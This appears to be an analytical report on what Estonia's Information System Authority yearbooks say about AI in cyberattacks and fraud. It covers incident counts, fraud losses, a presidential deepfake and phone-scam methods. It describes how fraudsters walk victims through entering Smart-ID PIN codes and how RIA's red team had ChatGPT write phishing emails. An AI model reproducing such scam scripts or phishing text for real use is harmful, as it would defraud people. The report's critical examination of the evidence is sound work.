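# What Estonia's Information System Authority Reports About AI in Cyberattacks and Fraud

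## What are the yearbooks, and what do their figures count?

The Estonian Information System Authority (Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet, RIA) is the state agency that runs Estonia's core digital services and oversees national cybersecurity. Each February it publishes a yearbook, *Cyber Security in Estonia*, about the year before. The 2023 to 2026 editions cover the years when generative AI (software that writes text or produces sound and images on request) came into everyday use and fraud in Estonia grew sharply. They describe criminals using AI. Foreign fraudsters used to write and speak Estonian badly or not at all, and the 2026 edition reports that this protection has collapsed. It is not obvious how much of that change AI explains. The yearbooks' record incident totals are weak evidence on the question because of what RIA counts and how it counts it.

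### The agency, the yearbook and the PIN codes

Each edition is named for the year it is published, so RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2025* (2025) covers 2024 and the 2026 edition covers 2025. The yearbook is closer to a magazine than a statistical report, with short articles on the year's attacks, interviews, advice to the public and a look at the year ahead. Observations and forecasts often appear on the same page.

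CERT-EE, RIA's incident response department, receives reports, registers incidents, blocks access to malicious sites and asks web hosts to take them down. RIA's cybersecurity arm has been called the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-EE) since March 2023. Its director is Gert Auväärt.

Much Estonian fraud depends on two short codes, PIN1 and PIN2, which people use with digital identity tools such as the phone-based Smart-ID and Mobile-ID. These tools let them log in to their banks and to state services, and sign documents. PIN1 proves who the user is, and PIN2 signs documents and approves payments. A criminal can exploit the codes without learning them, by starting a login at the victim's bank and then persuading the victim over the phone to type the codes into their own device. RIA's *May in cyberspace* (2025) describes callers who did this in the spring of 2025 by posing as staff of the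 Estonian Health Insurance Fund and offering an unused health benefit that the victim only had to "confirm".

Phishing is tricking people into giving up passwords, card details or codes through false messages or websites. RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2024* (2024) divides it into phishing for accounts and phishing for bank data. Phishing for bank data costs the victim money at once, while a stolen password may cause harm months or years later. In RIA's tests, about a third of recipients fell for the message, and 10–20% went on to enter the requested information.

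### What makes an incident

RIA's main figure is the number of "incidents with an impact". Its monthly bulletin, *Situation in cyberspace* (2026), defines these as incidents reported to CERT-EE that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or information systems. This means that someone saw data they should not have seen, something altered the data, or a system stopped working.

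An incident with an impact does not have to involve a criminal. RIA counted one in January 2025, when an expired certificate stopped the automatic border gates. It also counted most of the year's 917 service disruptions, which came largely from human error, configuration mistakes and faulty equipment. Failed attacks are not counted. In 2025 RIA registered 756 denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests to knock it offline, but included only the 95 that had an effect.

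Fraudulent websites fit the definition less well. RIA counts each one as an incident. Its *August in cyberspace* (2025) reports 759 incidents for the month, "286 of which were scam websites". A fake shop that nobody visited therefore adds as much to the total as a fake investment platform that took half a million euros from a single customer.

On this basis RIA counted 2,672 incidents in 2022, 3,314 in 2023, 6,515 in 2024 and 10,185 in 2025, yearly increases of 24%, 97% and 56%. It had already counted 3,139 incidents in 2017 and 3,473 in 2018, after which the number fell every year to 2,237 in 2021. The count did not pass its 2018 peak until 2024, although RIA later wrote that the total had doubled that year from "an already record-breaking level" in 2023.

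### Scam websites change category

The breakdown by type comes from the 2024 edition, from RIA's *The Cyber Security Yearbook* (2025) and from RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025*, the overview article of the 2026 edition. A malicious redirect (third row) is a website that sends visitors to a harmful one.

| Incidents with an impact | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1,722 | 4,224 | 2,809 |
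| Fraud | 546 | 624 | 4,524 |
| Malicious redirects | 113 | 565 | 1,266 |
| Service disruptions | 312 | 637 | 917 |
| Account takeovers | 207 | 134 | 96 |
| Data leaks | 26 | 68 | 59 |
| All incidents, including types not listed | 3,314 | 6,515 | 10,185 |
| Phishing and fraud together | 2,268 | 4,848 | 7,333 |
| Their share of all incidents | 68% | 74% | 72% |

Recorded phishing fell by a third in 2025 and recorded fraud rose sevenfold, mostly because RIA changed how it categorises incidents. In a February 2025 press release, RIA described the 4,224 phishing incidents of 2024 as "various phishing and scam websites". Its Estonian-language bulletin for January, *Olukord küberruumis jaanuar 2025* (2025), explains that the number of phishing pages dropped because RIA began registering scam pages (*petulehed*) as well that month. The number fell from 735 in December to 338 in January. Beside those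 338, RIA's *January in cyberspace* (2025) lists 592 fraudulent sites of other kinds, such as those that investment fraudsters use.

RIA must have counted the scam sites as fraud, because no other category is large enough to include them. Its monthly figures for scam sites, leaving out March and April, add up to 3,402 for 2025. The fraud category has 4,524 incidents. The phishing category has only 2,809, and it must also include the phishing sites, which RIA listed separately from the scam sites.

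This changes the meaning of the sevenfold rise. At most 1,122 of the 4,524 fraud incidents were something other than scam websites, and these include every phone scam and forged invoice that RIA registered as fraud. The true number is lower, because the scam websites from March and April have not been subtracted. In 2024 the category held 624 cases, all involving losses. The kinds of fraud counted that year may therefore have risen by up to 80% on RIA's count, or hardly at all.

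The move does not affect the combined figure for phishing and fraud, which more than doubled in 2024 and grew by half in 2025. All other incidents grew faster in 2025, by 71%, so the combined share fell from 74% to 72%. The combined figure is also preferable because the line between the two categories is blurred even after the change. In its overview of May 2025, published that June, RIA reported that criminals had set up fake online shops to steal card and internet banking data, which is phishing by any ordinary definition.

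The sum is not perfect, though. RIA writes in Estonian that it now registers scam pages "in addition" (*lisaks*). This could mean that staff began to log kinds of site they had previously ignored, as well as relabelling those they already logged. If so, some of the growth in 2025 came from recording more kinds of site.

### The money

The loss figures come from the Police and Border Guard Board and have followed quite a different trend from the incident counts. Fraudsters took at least €8.3 million from people in Estonia in 2023, including €3 million by telephone. In 2024 the total was nearly €8 million, including €4.8 million from investment fraud and €2.3 million from bank fraud. In 2025 it rose to €29 million, which RIA links to the Estonian language becoming less of a barrier to fraudsters.

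In 2024, phishing and fraud incidents more than doubled while losses fell slightly. In 2025, incidents rose by half while losses more than tripled. The incident count was therefore a poor gauge of harm in both years.

Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, RIA calls the €29 million "three times more than the year before", but it is about 3.6 times the published 2024 total of nearly €8 million. Either RIA rounded loosely, or the police have since raised the 2024 total to about €9.7 million. The edition's overview article gives no revised total, so the published figure is the one to use, though the exact multiple is uncertain.

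A few large cases have a large effect on the loss figures. RIA describes three victims from 2025: a man who moved €504,400 to a fake cryptocurrency platform, much of it from his company's accounts; a woman who lost at least €200,000 to a stranger she had met on Messenger; and a 71-year-old who sold two apartments and handed over €138,000 in cash. Together, their losses make up almost 3% of the national total. The engineering company Hekotek lost more than €1 million through a scheme that began with a phone call to its chief financial officer. In a count of incidents, each of these cases counts the same as a fake shop that CERT-EE found before any customers did.

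### What the counts leave out

No category records whether the criminals used AI. A phishing email is counted the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, and CERT-EE often couldn't tell which. When RIA writes about AI in attacks, it relies on its staff's judgement and on individual cases, and the total of 10,185 incidents is not evidence for or against what it writes.

The totals also depend on how many incidents staff find and victims report. Auväärt wrote in the 2024 edition that the cybersecurity arm had grown within a few years from about thirty people to more than a hundred, and a larger staff will find and register more incidents. Victims may also report more readily. Serhii Prokopenko, a Ukrainian security official whom RIA interviewed for the same edition, attributed part of Ukraine's rise in incidents to "more diligent reporting". RIA does not estimate this effect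 for Estonia.

According to RIA, new scam pages appear as quickly as hosting providers remove the old ones, so a gang that replaces its site five times can generate six incidents while running one fraud. Easier website-building, with or without AI, would raise the count even if the number of gangs and victims stayed the same.

The monthly numbers are erratic enough to warrant caution. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) for October lists 371 scam websites in May 2025, 30 in June and 345 in July. The June drop seems more likely to reflect a change in what CERT-EE was detecting or logging than fraudsters nearly stopping for a month.

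### The count for 2026

In RIA's press release for the latest edition, *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026), Auväärt predicted that the coming year would break records. He tied the forecast to AI, which he said criminals and "aggressive regimes" were using to attack "ever more quickly and effectively".

RIA's monthly totals allow a check on the first half of this. They are a fair guide to the annual figure, since those for 2025 add up to 10,211, only 26 more than the yearbook's total. The 2025 figures below come from RIA's *Situation in cyberspace April 2025* (2025) and the bulletin's September 2025 issue. The 2026 figures come from the bulletin's January, February and March issues and three RIA press releases, *April in cyberspace*, *June in cyberspace* and *July in cyberspace* (all 2026).

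| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1,121 | 768 |
| February | 909 | 804 |
| March | 533 | 886 |
| April | 1,000 | 1,138 |
| June | 413 | 1,232 |
| July | 783 | 1,044 |
| Six months together | 4,759 | 5,872 |

With May left out of both years, 2026 was 23% ahead of 2025 by the end of July. About three quarters of that lead comes from June, because June 2025 was unusually quiet. Without June, the lead shrinks to 7%, and at the end of March, 2026 was slightly behind 2025. Even so, a new record looks likely. May and August to December would have to average 719 incidents a month for 2026 to pass the current record of 10,185, and every 2026 month in the table is above that average.

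It is unclear whether AI has much to do with the increase. Scam websites were not driving it early in the year. RIA counted 953 from January to March 2026, compared with 941 in January and February 2025 alone. In April it reported a surge in phishing, with emails in the name of LHV Bank costing victims thousands of euros. But in July RIA also found more than a hundred defaced Estonian websites. Most ran on Joomla, a content management system, and the intruders had probably got in through security holes in its plugins. RIA analyst Dorel Kiik thought it was most likely vandalism. If CERT-EE registered each site separately, as it does with scam pages, this one episode accounted for about a tenth of July's incidents.

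## What have the yearbooks said attackers do with AI?

RIA's incident categories don't record whether AI was used, so its account of AI comes from the yearbooks' articles. These contain three kinds of statements about AI: observed cases, in which someone used AI in a particular event; general claims about what criminals do, which don't point to an event; and forecasts of what criminals may do later. The 2024 to 2026 editions contain many general claims and forecasts but only three cases of attackers using AI. RIA gives no evidence that AI was involved in one of the three, the 2023 attacks on Estonian heating and water systems.

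| Edition | Main statements about AI | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI already generates phishing and other scams | General claim |
| 2024 | AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and states | Forecast |
| 2024 | RIA's own testers had ChatGPT write phishing emails | Observed, but not a real attack |
| 2025 | Phishing emails are more sophisticated, and criminals generate attack code | General claim |
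| 2025 | Attackers used AI-generated code against heating plants and water stations in 2023 | Observed case, no evidence given |
| 2026 | Criminals use AI for phishing emails, messages and websites | General claim |
| 2026 | A deepfake of President Alar Karis promoted an investment scam | Observed case |
| 2026 | North Korean job applicants used AI-made video and images | Observed case, mostly abroad |
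| 2026 | States and criminals increasingly use AI to scale up their work | General claim |
| 2026 | Machines will very likely start making scam calls | Forecast |

This account starts with the 2024 yearbook, but RIA's earlier quarterly review, *Trendid ja tähelepanekud küberruumis IV kvartal 2022* (January 2023), describes a wave of phishing at the end of 2022 that impersonated banks and delivery companies. Without mentioning AI, RIA noted that the language in these messages was now generally correct. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November 2022, so it is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

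### Four sentences in 2024

The main passage on AI in the 2024 edition is four sentences long, near the end of a 60-page magazine, and gives no examples. RIA writes that AI is already generating phishing and other scams, and that it could become "a powerful cyber weapon" in the hands of criminals and states. RIA adds that defenders can use it too, for anything from drafting a contingency plan to monitoring systems in real time.

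The edition's article on fraud mentions AI once, in a sentence about new technologies joining "old tools and tricks". It then describes an industry that relies on human labour, with hundreds of staff working from scripts in large call centres. One wins the victim's trust, another pitches the investment and a third explains how to make the payment. The article also tells the stories of five victims, and AI does not appear in any of them.

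A box about RIA's Red Team, which attacks organisations at their own request to find weaknesses, describes how the team asked ChatGPT for phishing ideas. One result was an email about a new policy on monitoring employees' workstations, which staff could supposedly read on a website. The policy text was boilerplate, but RIA thought it might fool someone who only skimmed it. ChatGPT could also write the code for the phishing page. Its Estonian needed editing to remove a few giveaways, apparently carried over from English syntax.

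By early 2024, RIA knew first-hand that a chatbot could do much of the work of a phishing campaign in Estonian if someone who knew the language tidied up the text. This is good evidence of what the tool could do, but not of how many criminals were using it. RIA also doesn't report whether the AI-written emails fooled more people than those its staff wrote, although the team had sent test emails to more than 14,000 people and was in a good position to compare them.

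In the edition's other forecast about AI, Serhii Prokopenko, the Ukrainian security official, expected information operations to become more sophisticated in 2024, including some with an AI component.

### The heating and water attacks

In the 2025 edition's outlook article, *What to expect in cyberspace in 2025*, RIA writes that criminals now use AI to generate attack code as well as better phishing emails. It adds that "in hindsight" it has become clear that attackers used AI-generated code against Estonian heating plants and water stations at the end of 2023. This is the most serious claim about AI in any edition because it concerns physical infrastructure.

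RIA had described the same attacks a year earlier. In late November 2023, attackers took down the control systems of eight boiler units at a district heating company. The company switched the boilers to manual mode and heating was never at risk, but it had to replace the damaged equipment. At least two other Estonian companies, one in water supply and one in construction, suffered similar attacks.

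The attackers were looking for Israeli-made programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run machinery) in any country. They also targeted water utilities in the United States. In December a similar attack in County Mayo, Ireland, left 160 households without water for two days. The attackers in Estonia claimed to be a group with an Iranian background, responding to the conflict between Israel and Hamas. The 2024 edition covers these events in its foreword, its overview of the year and its article on international events, and none of the three mentions AI.

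The two editions don't necessarily conflict. The 2024 edition came out little more than two months after the attacks, and investigators may have learned more afterwards. But the later claim is a single sentence. RIA doesn't explain who established it, what the code did or how anyone could tell that a model had written it, which is hard to do because code rarely carries a reliable mark of its author. It is also unclear whether AI affected the outcome. It may have let unskilled attackers do something they otherwise couldn't, or just saved skilled ones some time.

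RIA follows the claim with a report that OpenAI published in October 2024 on misuse of its chatbot, ChatGPT. According to RIA, OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to write malware and phishing messages and to spread disinformation, and it named China, Iran and Russia.

The reference to Iran makes the Estonian claim more plausible, given the background the 2023 attackers claimed, but it doesn't confirm the claim. To confirm it, OpenAI would have had to connect a particular group's use of ChatGPT with code that ran in the Estonian attacks. RIA doesn't say that OpenAI did this, and it doesn't cite the report as the source of its claim.

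OpenAI's report may still be the source of RIA's claim in hindsight, since it was published between the two editions. If so, the claim is probably an inference from what suspected attackers typed into a chatbot. It would be much stronger if RIA or the police had recovered code in Estonia and found signs that a model wrote it. Because the basis is unknown, the claim is best treated as an unexplained assertion by an agency that was well placed to know. A year later, RIA's overview of 2025 and its article on global events did not return to AI-written attack code.

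### More websites than ever

In the 2024 and 2025 editions, the main passages on AI were in the outlook for the coming year. The 2026 edition discusses AI in its overview of the previous year, where RIA writes that criminals have used it "for some time" to generate phishing emails, messages and websites. The article's illustration is more dramatic than its text, showing small figures pushing siege engines towards a wall, with a brain labelled "AI" at the end of each battering ram.

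RIA adds that it detected more scam websites in 2025 than ever before, mostly posing as online shops or investment platforms.

This is what one would expect if AI had made such sites cheaper to produce. Tanel Tammet, a computer science professor at Tallinn University of Technology, describes a similar effect in *Cyber criminals increasingly utilize artificial intelligence*, an article from ERR News, the English-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster. He says that fake shipping bills and invoices used to require a lot of manpower, and that tools such as ChatGPT make them cheaper, more credible and easier to tailor to the recipient. A fake shop also needs a lot of text, such as product descriptions and delivery terms. Because hosting providers keep taking the sites down, a gang has to rebuild them quickly, and so gains more from automation than it would if they stayed up.

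RIA counts scam websites but does not record how criminals made them. Fraudsters can copy a real company's page or reuse an old template without AI, and they were already sending Estonians to fake bank and parcel delivery pages in 2022.

The growth in the count doesn't closely track the progress of AI either. RIA found about 2.5 times as many phishing and scam websites in 2024 as in 2023. If the phishing category still consisted of websites in 2025, the count grew by 47% to 74% that year, depending on how many of the fraud incidents were also websites. That growth was slower than in 2024, even though AI tools had improved. The number of fraudulent sites CERT-EE recorded then fell from 1,143 in the last quarter of 2025 to 953 in the first quarter of 2026, according to RIA's monthly figures.

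AI could still play a large role, since changes in detection or in the number of gangs could hide its effect. RIA could test this better by examining a sample of the sites for signs of machine-written text or code and publishing how many had them, though this would miss well-edited sites.

### The president's deepfake

The clearest case of AI in a scam aimed at Estonians is a deepfake, which is video, images or sound made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. RIA's *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, another article in the 2026 edition, describes a video that circulated in 2025 and seemed to show President Alar Karis urging viewers to invest in a new state scheme with a guaranteed income of €870 a week. A caption invited viewers to put in €220 that day and receive their first payment the next.

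Here RIA identifies a specific video, prints a screenshot of it and explains what was fake. It doesn't report whether anyone lost money because of the video. People in Estonia lost nearly €6 million to investment scams in 2025, but the article doesn't attribute any of that sum to deepfakes.

The article's four examples of investment victims suggest where such a video might fit. A 68-year-old woman left her contact details after finding an online advertisement and lost nearly €15,000. A 39-year-old man joined a WhatsApp group after seeing an advertisement on Facebook and lost more than €28,000. In both cases someone posing as a broker guided the victim through the transfers, and RIA does not mention a deepfake. A fake president could attract people as these advertisements did, perhaps more effectively, but the fraudsters would still need someone or something to keep the victim paying, which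 people did in 2025, according to RIA.

The article's examples of fraudsters posing as company managers are much simpler, even though the same technology would seem to have an obvious use there. In August 2025, an employee at an Estonian company bought about €550 of gift cards after receiving an email in the chief executive's name and then messages on WhatsApp. RIA does not mention AI here either, but a chatbot could easily have written the messages.

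### Job applicants from North Korea

RIA's *The global cyber landscape in 2025*, also from the 2026 edition, reports that hundreds of North Korean impostors used false identities and AI-generated video and images to try to get jobs at global companies. Their aims included stealing internal information, planting malware for later extortion and earning wages for the North Korean state. According to a Google analysis cited by RIA, such workers also targeted several European defence companies. One individual used at least 12 identities.

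This use of AI for deception is well described, but the evidence linking it to Estonia is weak. RIA says recruiters at some international companies operating in the country have "reportedly" come across the scheme. It doesn't name the companies or its source, or say whether the applicants they met had used AI.

In the same article, RIA says in general terms that both state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use AI to enhance and scale up their activities. But its accounts of the year's most expensive attacks don't mention AI. One of these attacks halted production at several Jaguar Land Rover plants for five weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. RIA also describes hacktivists interfering with water and dam controls in Norway, Canada and Denmark, much as attackers had done in Estonia in 2023. It judges their capabilities "relatively unsophisticated" and does not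 mention AI-written code.

### From the yearbook to autumn 2026

RIA's explanation for the rising number of incidents has shifted towards AI. In the 2025 edition, RIA expected another record year because criminals were becoming more capable and more people knew to report incidents. When Auväärt predicted a record for 2026, he pointed to criminals and hostile states using AI.

In March 2026 RIA published a blog post on AI in cyberattacks. RIA's English summary says in general terms that AI lets criminals write convincing phishing emails in seconds, automate attacks and adapt malware faster than before, and that attacks are becoming more sophisticated and better targeted. The post also discussed how attackers might use AI in the coming years. The summary again includes malware among attackers' uses of AI, whereas the yearbook's overview a month earlier had listed only emails, messages and websites.

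The incidents in the same monthly bulletin offer little support for these claims. Phishing emails in the name of LHV Bank asked customers to log in and update their data, and RIA pointed to the suspicious addresses they came from. Scam websites imitating state agencies and media portals tried to draw people to an investment platform. AI could have helped with either, but RIA did not report that it had. The month's most destructive attack abroad hit Stryker, an American medical device manufacturer, and wiped about 200,000 employee devices. According to initial assessments, the attackers had gained control of a powerful administrator account. RIA did not report any use of AI in this attack either.

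RIA now follows the subject more regularly. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes a weekly blog roundup of AI-related security news and occasional longer analyses. In May, RIA's chief architect, Tarmo Hanga, joined a panel on AI as an attack tool. *Estonian CyberTech Cluster Cyber Threat Webinar Focused on AI* (2026), published by the Estonian IT industry association ITL, gives no cases but summarises the discussion's general message that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, while also helping organisations automate their defences.

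A cyberattack in the autumn resembled the incidents of 2023. According to Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026), which is based on a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the attack heated a refrigerated display case at a Selver supermarket to 50 degrees. Similar incidents occurred in 11 European countries. In the same article, Tammet says AI helps attackers work faster and lets people with less technical expertise launch attacks.

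Daily Baltic reports no evidence that AI was behind the attack on the supermarket, and Tammet's point is about attackers in general. The article's only statement from RIA comes from Mai Kraft, by then head of its cybersecurity centre, who said that complete protection was impossible and that the country had to be ready to recover quickly.

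## Did AI remove the protection that the Estonian language gave?

RIA attributes the fluent Estonian that phone scam victims heard in 2025 to foreign call centres that recruited Estonian speakers. AI is a more likely explanation for the fluent Estonian in written scams, though not in all of them.

### How the barrier worked

Estonian has only about a million speakers, and machine translation into it was poor for years. A foreign gang could send badly written messages or pay someone who knew the language, and the market was probably too small to justify the expense. Bad grammar was therefore one of the easiest ways to spot a scam. An older ERR News report, *RIA warns of fraudulent emails connected to income tax rebates*, describes a typical case in which messages in bad Estonian asked for credit card details and came from an address unconnected to the tax board.

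Bad Estonian could still reveal a malicious email after chatbots arrived. RIA's *There were two major waves of malware and phishing emails in Estonia* (2024) describes a mass mailing on 23 February 2024 in "error-riddled Estonian", almost fifteen months after ChatGPT came out. But RIA had already found generally correct language in the phishing wave of late 2022, so some gangs probably managed to write well without AI.

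Phone scammers usually gave themselves away by speaking Russian. The Baltic Guide's *We know Estonia* reports that in June 2023 the telecoms company Elisa warned customers about Russian-speaking callers who claimed to represent it. In its 2024 edition, RIA describes a call from a Russian speaker posing as a Police and Border Guard official. He told the victim that a fraudster had drawn up a notarised power of attorney in the victim's name and that they had to act at once to protect their money. The victim entered the PIN codes of their ID card. The next day they learned that someone had tried and failed to take out a €5,000 loan, and had stolen €10,000 from their account and more than €1,500 from their spouse's.

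Real police officers would normally speak Estonian to an Estonian speaker, so a call in Russian should have made many people hang up. But Russian is the first language of more than a quarter of Estonia's residents, and many others understand it. The language barrier never protected everyone, and the police counted 524 victims of telephone fraud in 2023.

### RIA described the loss afterwards

The case that AI removed this protection would be stronger if RIA had predicted that machine translation or language models would weaken it. The closest early remark is from RIA's Tarmo Hanga, who told ERR News in 2023 or early 2024 that AI writes in a consistent, professional style. He was talking about scam letters in general, not about Estonian.

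RIA gives no such warning in the 2024 edition's overview, fraud article or outlook. In the 2025 edition, *Fraudsters made off with millions* gives three reasons why so many scams succeed: messages have become more convincing, busy people let their guard down, and online shoppers are often waiting for a parcel. Language is not among them. That edition's overview, *Another record year we did not need*, doesn't mention language either, and the outlook's line about AI and more sophisticated phishing emails doesn't refer to Estonian.

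RIA therefore first covers the subject properly in its 2026 edition, after the damage was done. That edition says "warning signs had appeared earlier", but RIA's main articles on fraud in the two previous editions did not report them.

### Recruited speakers

In its overview of 2025, RIA writes that the language barrier used to offer at least some protection, but that "in 2025, that defence collapsed". It attributes this to foreign scam call centres recruiting Estonian speakers. RIA adds that a single scam now often involves two or three fluent speakers, who play, for example, a Health Insurance Fund employee, a bank official and a police officer.

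RIA writes that real people have carried out the phone scams "so far", but that machines will very likely start calling in the coming years, given how quickly AI is learning Estonian. It expects the machines to be less persuasive than humans at first and to make up for this by calling more people. The overview attributes only written material to AI.

In *Trust that endures*, the foreword to the 2026 edition, RIA's cybersecurity director Auväärt blames the spread of fraud on "the disappearance of language barriers" and skilful manipulation, particularly over the phone. He mentions AI in a separate paragraph, where he says it makes cyberattacks faster and harder to detect.

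This distinction is easy to lose in a summary. Digital Watch's *AI fuels rise in cyber scams* attributes fluent Estonian messages to AI, then reports that accurate language has also made fraudulent calls harder to identify. A reader could reasonably conclude that AI was behind the calls, which is the opposite of RIA's account.

RIA doesn't report how many Estonian speakers the call centres recruited, where they found them or how investigators learned of the recruitment. It also doesn't discuss whether the recruits used AI, for instance to draft their scripts.

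It is plausible, though, that scam call centres recruit Estonian speakers, because fraud brings in enough money to pay them. The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* reports that 3,685 people in Estonia lost nearly €31 million to fraud in 2025, or about €8,400 each. That total is slightly higher than RIA's. In ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses*, Jaagup Toompuu, who heads the Estonian police's fraud centre, describes the scammers as running a business that keeps trying to improve.

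### One theft in three calls

RIA describes how a non-profit organisation lost more than €120,000 in 2025. The first caller said he was an electrical switchboard installer. The person who answered was expecting an installer at a construction site, so they made an appointment. At the end of the call, the man asked them to confirm the appointment with Smart-ID, and they entered PIN1. This probably approved a login at the organisation's bank that the fraudsters had started.

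Callers posing as a police officer and a bank employee then told the victim that someone had illegally accessed the account and made several transactions. The claim of illegal access was true if the login had worked. The victim repeatedly entered PIN1 and PIN2, believing this would reverse the transactions, and so authorised the theft.

RIA doesn't say which language these callers used, but their roles closely match the ones it assigns to fluent Estonian speakers in its overview. Fluency probably mattered least in the first call. People who speak Russian or halting Estonian are not unusual on Estonian building sites, and the call was believable largely because the victim happened to be expecting an installer. An Estonian customer would be much more suspicious of a police officer or bank official who couldn't speak Estonian. These two callers also had to calm a frightened person, answer unexpected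 questions and explain why yet another code was necessary, which a recorded message can't do.

In the Hekotek case, the fraudsters needed the victim's cooperation for a shorter time. Posing as Health Insurance Fund staff, they got enough information from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) to create a new Smart-ID account in the CFO's name. In further calls, they posed as a bank and the police and gained access to the CFO's computer through AnyDesk, a remote desktop program. They could then approve payments themselves, and within two hours they made 52 transfers worth €1.6 million, some of which was recovered.

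The method may also work across borders. Fraudsters tried the same sequence of electrician, bank and police on a Latvian project manager at the Estonian newspaper *Äripäev*, who became suspicious and contacted the bank. RIA doesn't report what language the fraudsters spoke.

### The police account

The Estonian police appear to contradict RIA. ERR News' *Phone scammers using Estonian numbers, building trust to target victims* opens with a police warning that scammers are now using AI to call in Estonian and imitate people the victims know. The article is undated but probably from spring 2025, because it mentions Estonian-language calls a week earlier from people claiming to be from the Health Board and promising lower healthcare fees, and RIA recorded similar calls in the name of the Health Insurance Fund in April 2025. If that date is right, the police described AI callers about nine months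 before RIA wrote, in the edition it released on 4 February 2026, that the callers had all been human.

The warning combines synthetic voices, which can speak Estonian without imitating anyone in particular, with voice cloning, which imitates a specific person. Cloning the voice of a victim's daughter, for example, requires a recording of her. Cloning would suit the scam in which a relative has supposedly had an accident. It would add little to the three-caller scheme, because victims don't know what the police officer or bank official is supposed to sound like.

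The article gives no example of either. Its police source is Urmet Tambre, head of the North Prefecture's criminal bureau, and none of the remarks attributed to him by name mentions AI. He describes accident stories, couriers who collect cash from elderly people, and pairs of calls in which a fake postal worker asks for an address and a fake police officer then asks for PIN codes. He also says criminals make automated calls with SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, but a person can still do the talking on such calls. The claim about AI may have started as a remark about automatic dialling, or Tambre may have known of cases he didn't describe.

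Later that year, Viktor Tkatšenko, who heads anti-money laundering at Citadele Bank, similarly said in ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia* (2025) that fraudsters increasingly speak Estonian and use AI to seem credible. His claim is compatible with RIA's account if people do the speaking and AI produces the emails and websites.

RIA's version is the better supported of the two. It covers the whole of 2025, draws on police reports as well as RIA's own, and gives a specific mechanism. The claim about AI callers cites no victim, recording or investigation, and no documented case of voice cloning or machine-made scam calls in Estonian seems to have emerged in 2026 either. In neighbouring Finland, police were still describing cloned voices largely as a future danger in October 2026, according to *Poliisi varoittaa* (Tuuri, 2026). A few such calls may well have happened in Estonia without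 anyone recognising them, but there is no sign that they were common enough to explain the losses.

### The raids in Ukraine

Raids on Ukrainian call centres in August 2026 gave a rough indication of who was calling. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities, working with German police, carried out 411 searches and seized 1,794 workstations, 1,346 phones and 5,200 SIM cards. The operators posed as bank officials, brokers and law enforcement, and some of the operations targeted people in the European Union. The industry was well established, and Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau is investigating whether senior prosecutors, police and security officials ran a protection racket for it (Sukhov, *The rise and fall of Ukraine's scam call center industry*, 2026).

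Reports of this type of crime to the Estonian police then fell sharply, according to Lenta.ru's *В Эстонии заметили одну деталь после закрытия кол-центров на Украине* (2026). In Lenta.ru's *Украинские мошеннические кол-центры возобновили работу* (2026), Toompuu said his centre had recorded no scam calls from the start of August, but that the calls resumed in September. Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet with an obvious interest in Ukrainian crime, but one article relayed the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* and the other an interview with the Ukrainian outlet *Ekonomichna Pravda*.

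This is strong evidence that the calls to Estonia depended on a limited number of physical offices, but weaker evidence that every voice was human, since the police could also have seized computers running automated callers. However, software would be easy to restart in another country, and a gap of several weeks is closer to the time it takes to find new premises and staff. The recovery was still quick, and Kätlin Kukk, head of security at SEB bank, says in Daily Baltic's *Psychologist urges critical thinking to resist scams* (2026) that criminals have backup plans for such closures.

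Elisa's latest defence also relies on the callers being human. Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia implements AI system designed to combat scammers* describes an AI that answers scam calls in place of a customer, to waste the criminals' time and make the calls unprofitable. This makes sense if a call centre is paying someone to talk. It would achieve much less against an automated caller, because the extra minutes would cost the criminals little.

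### Where the losses grew

Losses to investment fraud rose by about a quarter to a third, from €4.8 million in 2024 to €6.3 million in 2025 on the Banking Association's figures, or to nearly €6 million on RIA's. One would have expected faster growth if AI-written material had been the main cause of the 2025 surge, because investment fraud relies heavily on advertisements and convincing websites, and the deepfake of President Karis promoted it.

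Bank fraud, in which criminals go after personal data and PIN codes, grew much faster. ERR News reports losses of €2.3 million in 2024 and €6.1 million in the first eight months of 2025, about four times as much per month. Some of this fraud starts with an email or a fake bank page, so AI may have contributed, but the steepest growth was in the type of fraud where a fluent caller helps most.

Victims lost close to €11.5 million to scam calls in 2025, according to the Banking Association, while police attributed €3 million in losses to telephone fraud in 2023. Scam calls were the largest category, but they account for at most about half of the increase in total losses since 2024. The association's four main categories add up to about €22 million, which leaves nearly €9 million for other kinds of fraud. Written scams, possibly written with AI, could account for part of that €9 million.

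Losses then levelled off while AI kept improving. Police received 1,816 reports of phone and online fraud in the first half of 2026, with losses of €13.2 million, according to nra.lv's *Krāpnieki izkrāpj miljoniem eiro* (2026). Both figures are close to half of the 2025 totals, and the period ended before the August raids. Better public awareness may have offset better scams, but these figures show no sign of the surge in machine calls that RIA expects.

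Besides the language barrier, Estonians lost the protection of seeing a foreign number when scammers called. Tambre told ERR News that scam calls can now display Estonia's +372 country code, and that people's trust in phone calls surged again once they could. Many Estonians don't answer foreign numbers, so even a fluent Estonian speaker calling from one would often have gone unanswered. In October 2025, police in Latvia seized 40,000 active SIM cards from a network that sold phone numbers to fraudsters. The effect of local numbers is hard to separate from that of local speech because victims encountered both at once.

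Smart-ID is another part of the explanation. Arnis Paršovs, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Tartu, argues in *Banks fail to implement measures against Smart-ID phishing* that large-scale phishing began in 2019, after Estonian banks replaced password cards with Smart-ID. He points out that a caller previously had to ask for the passwords outright. Smart-ID was widespread long before 2025, so it doesn't explain why losses jumped that year, but it does help explain why a caller with a convincing voice could take so much money once they had the victim's attention.

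### How good is machine Estonian?

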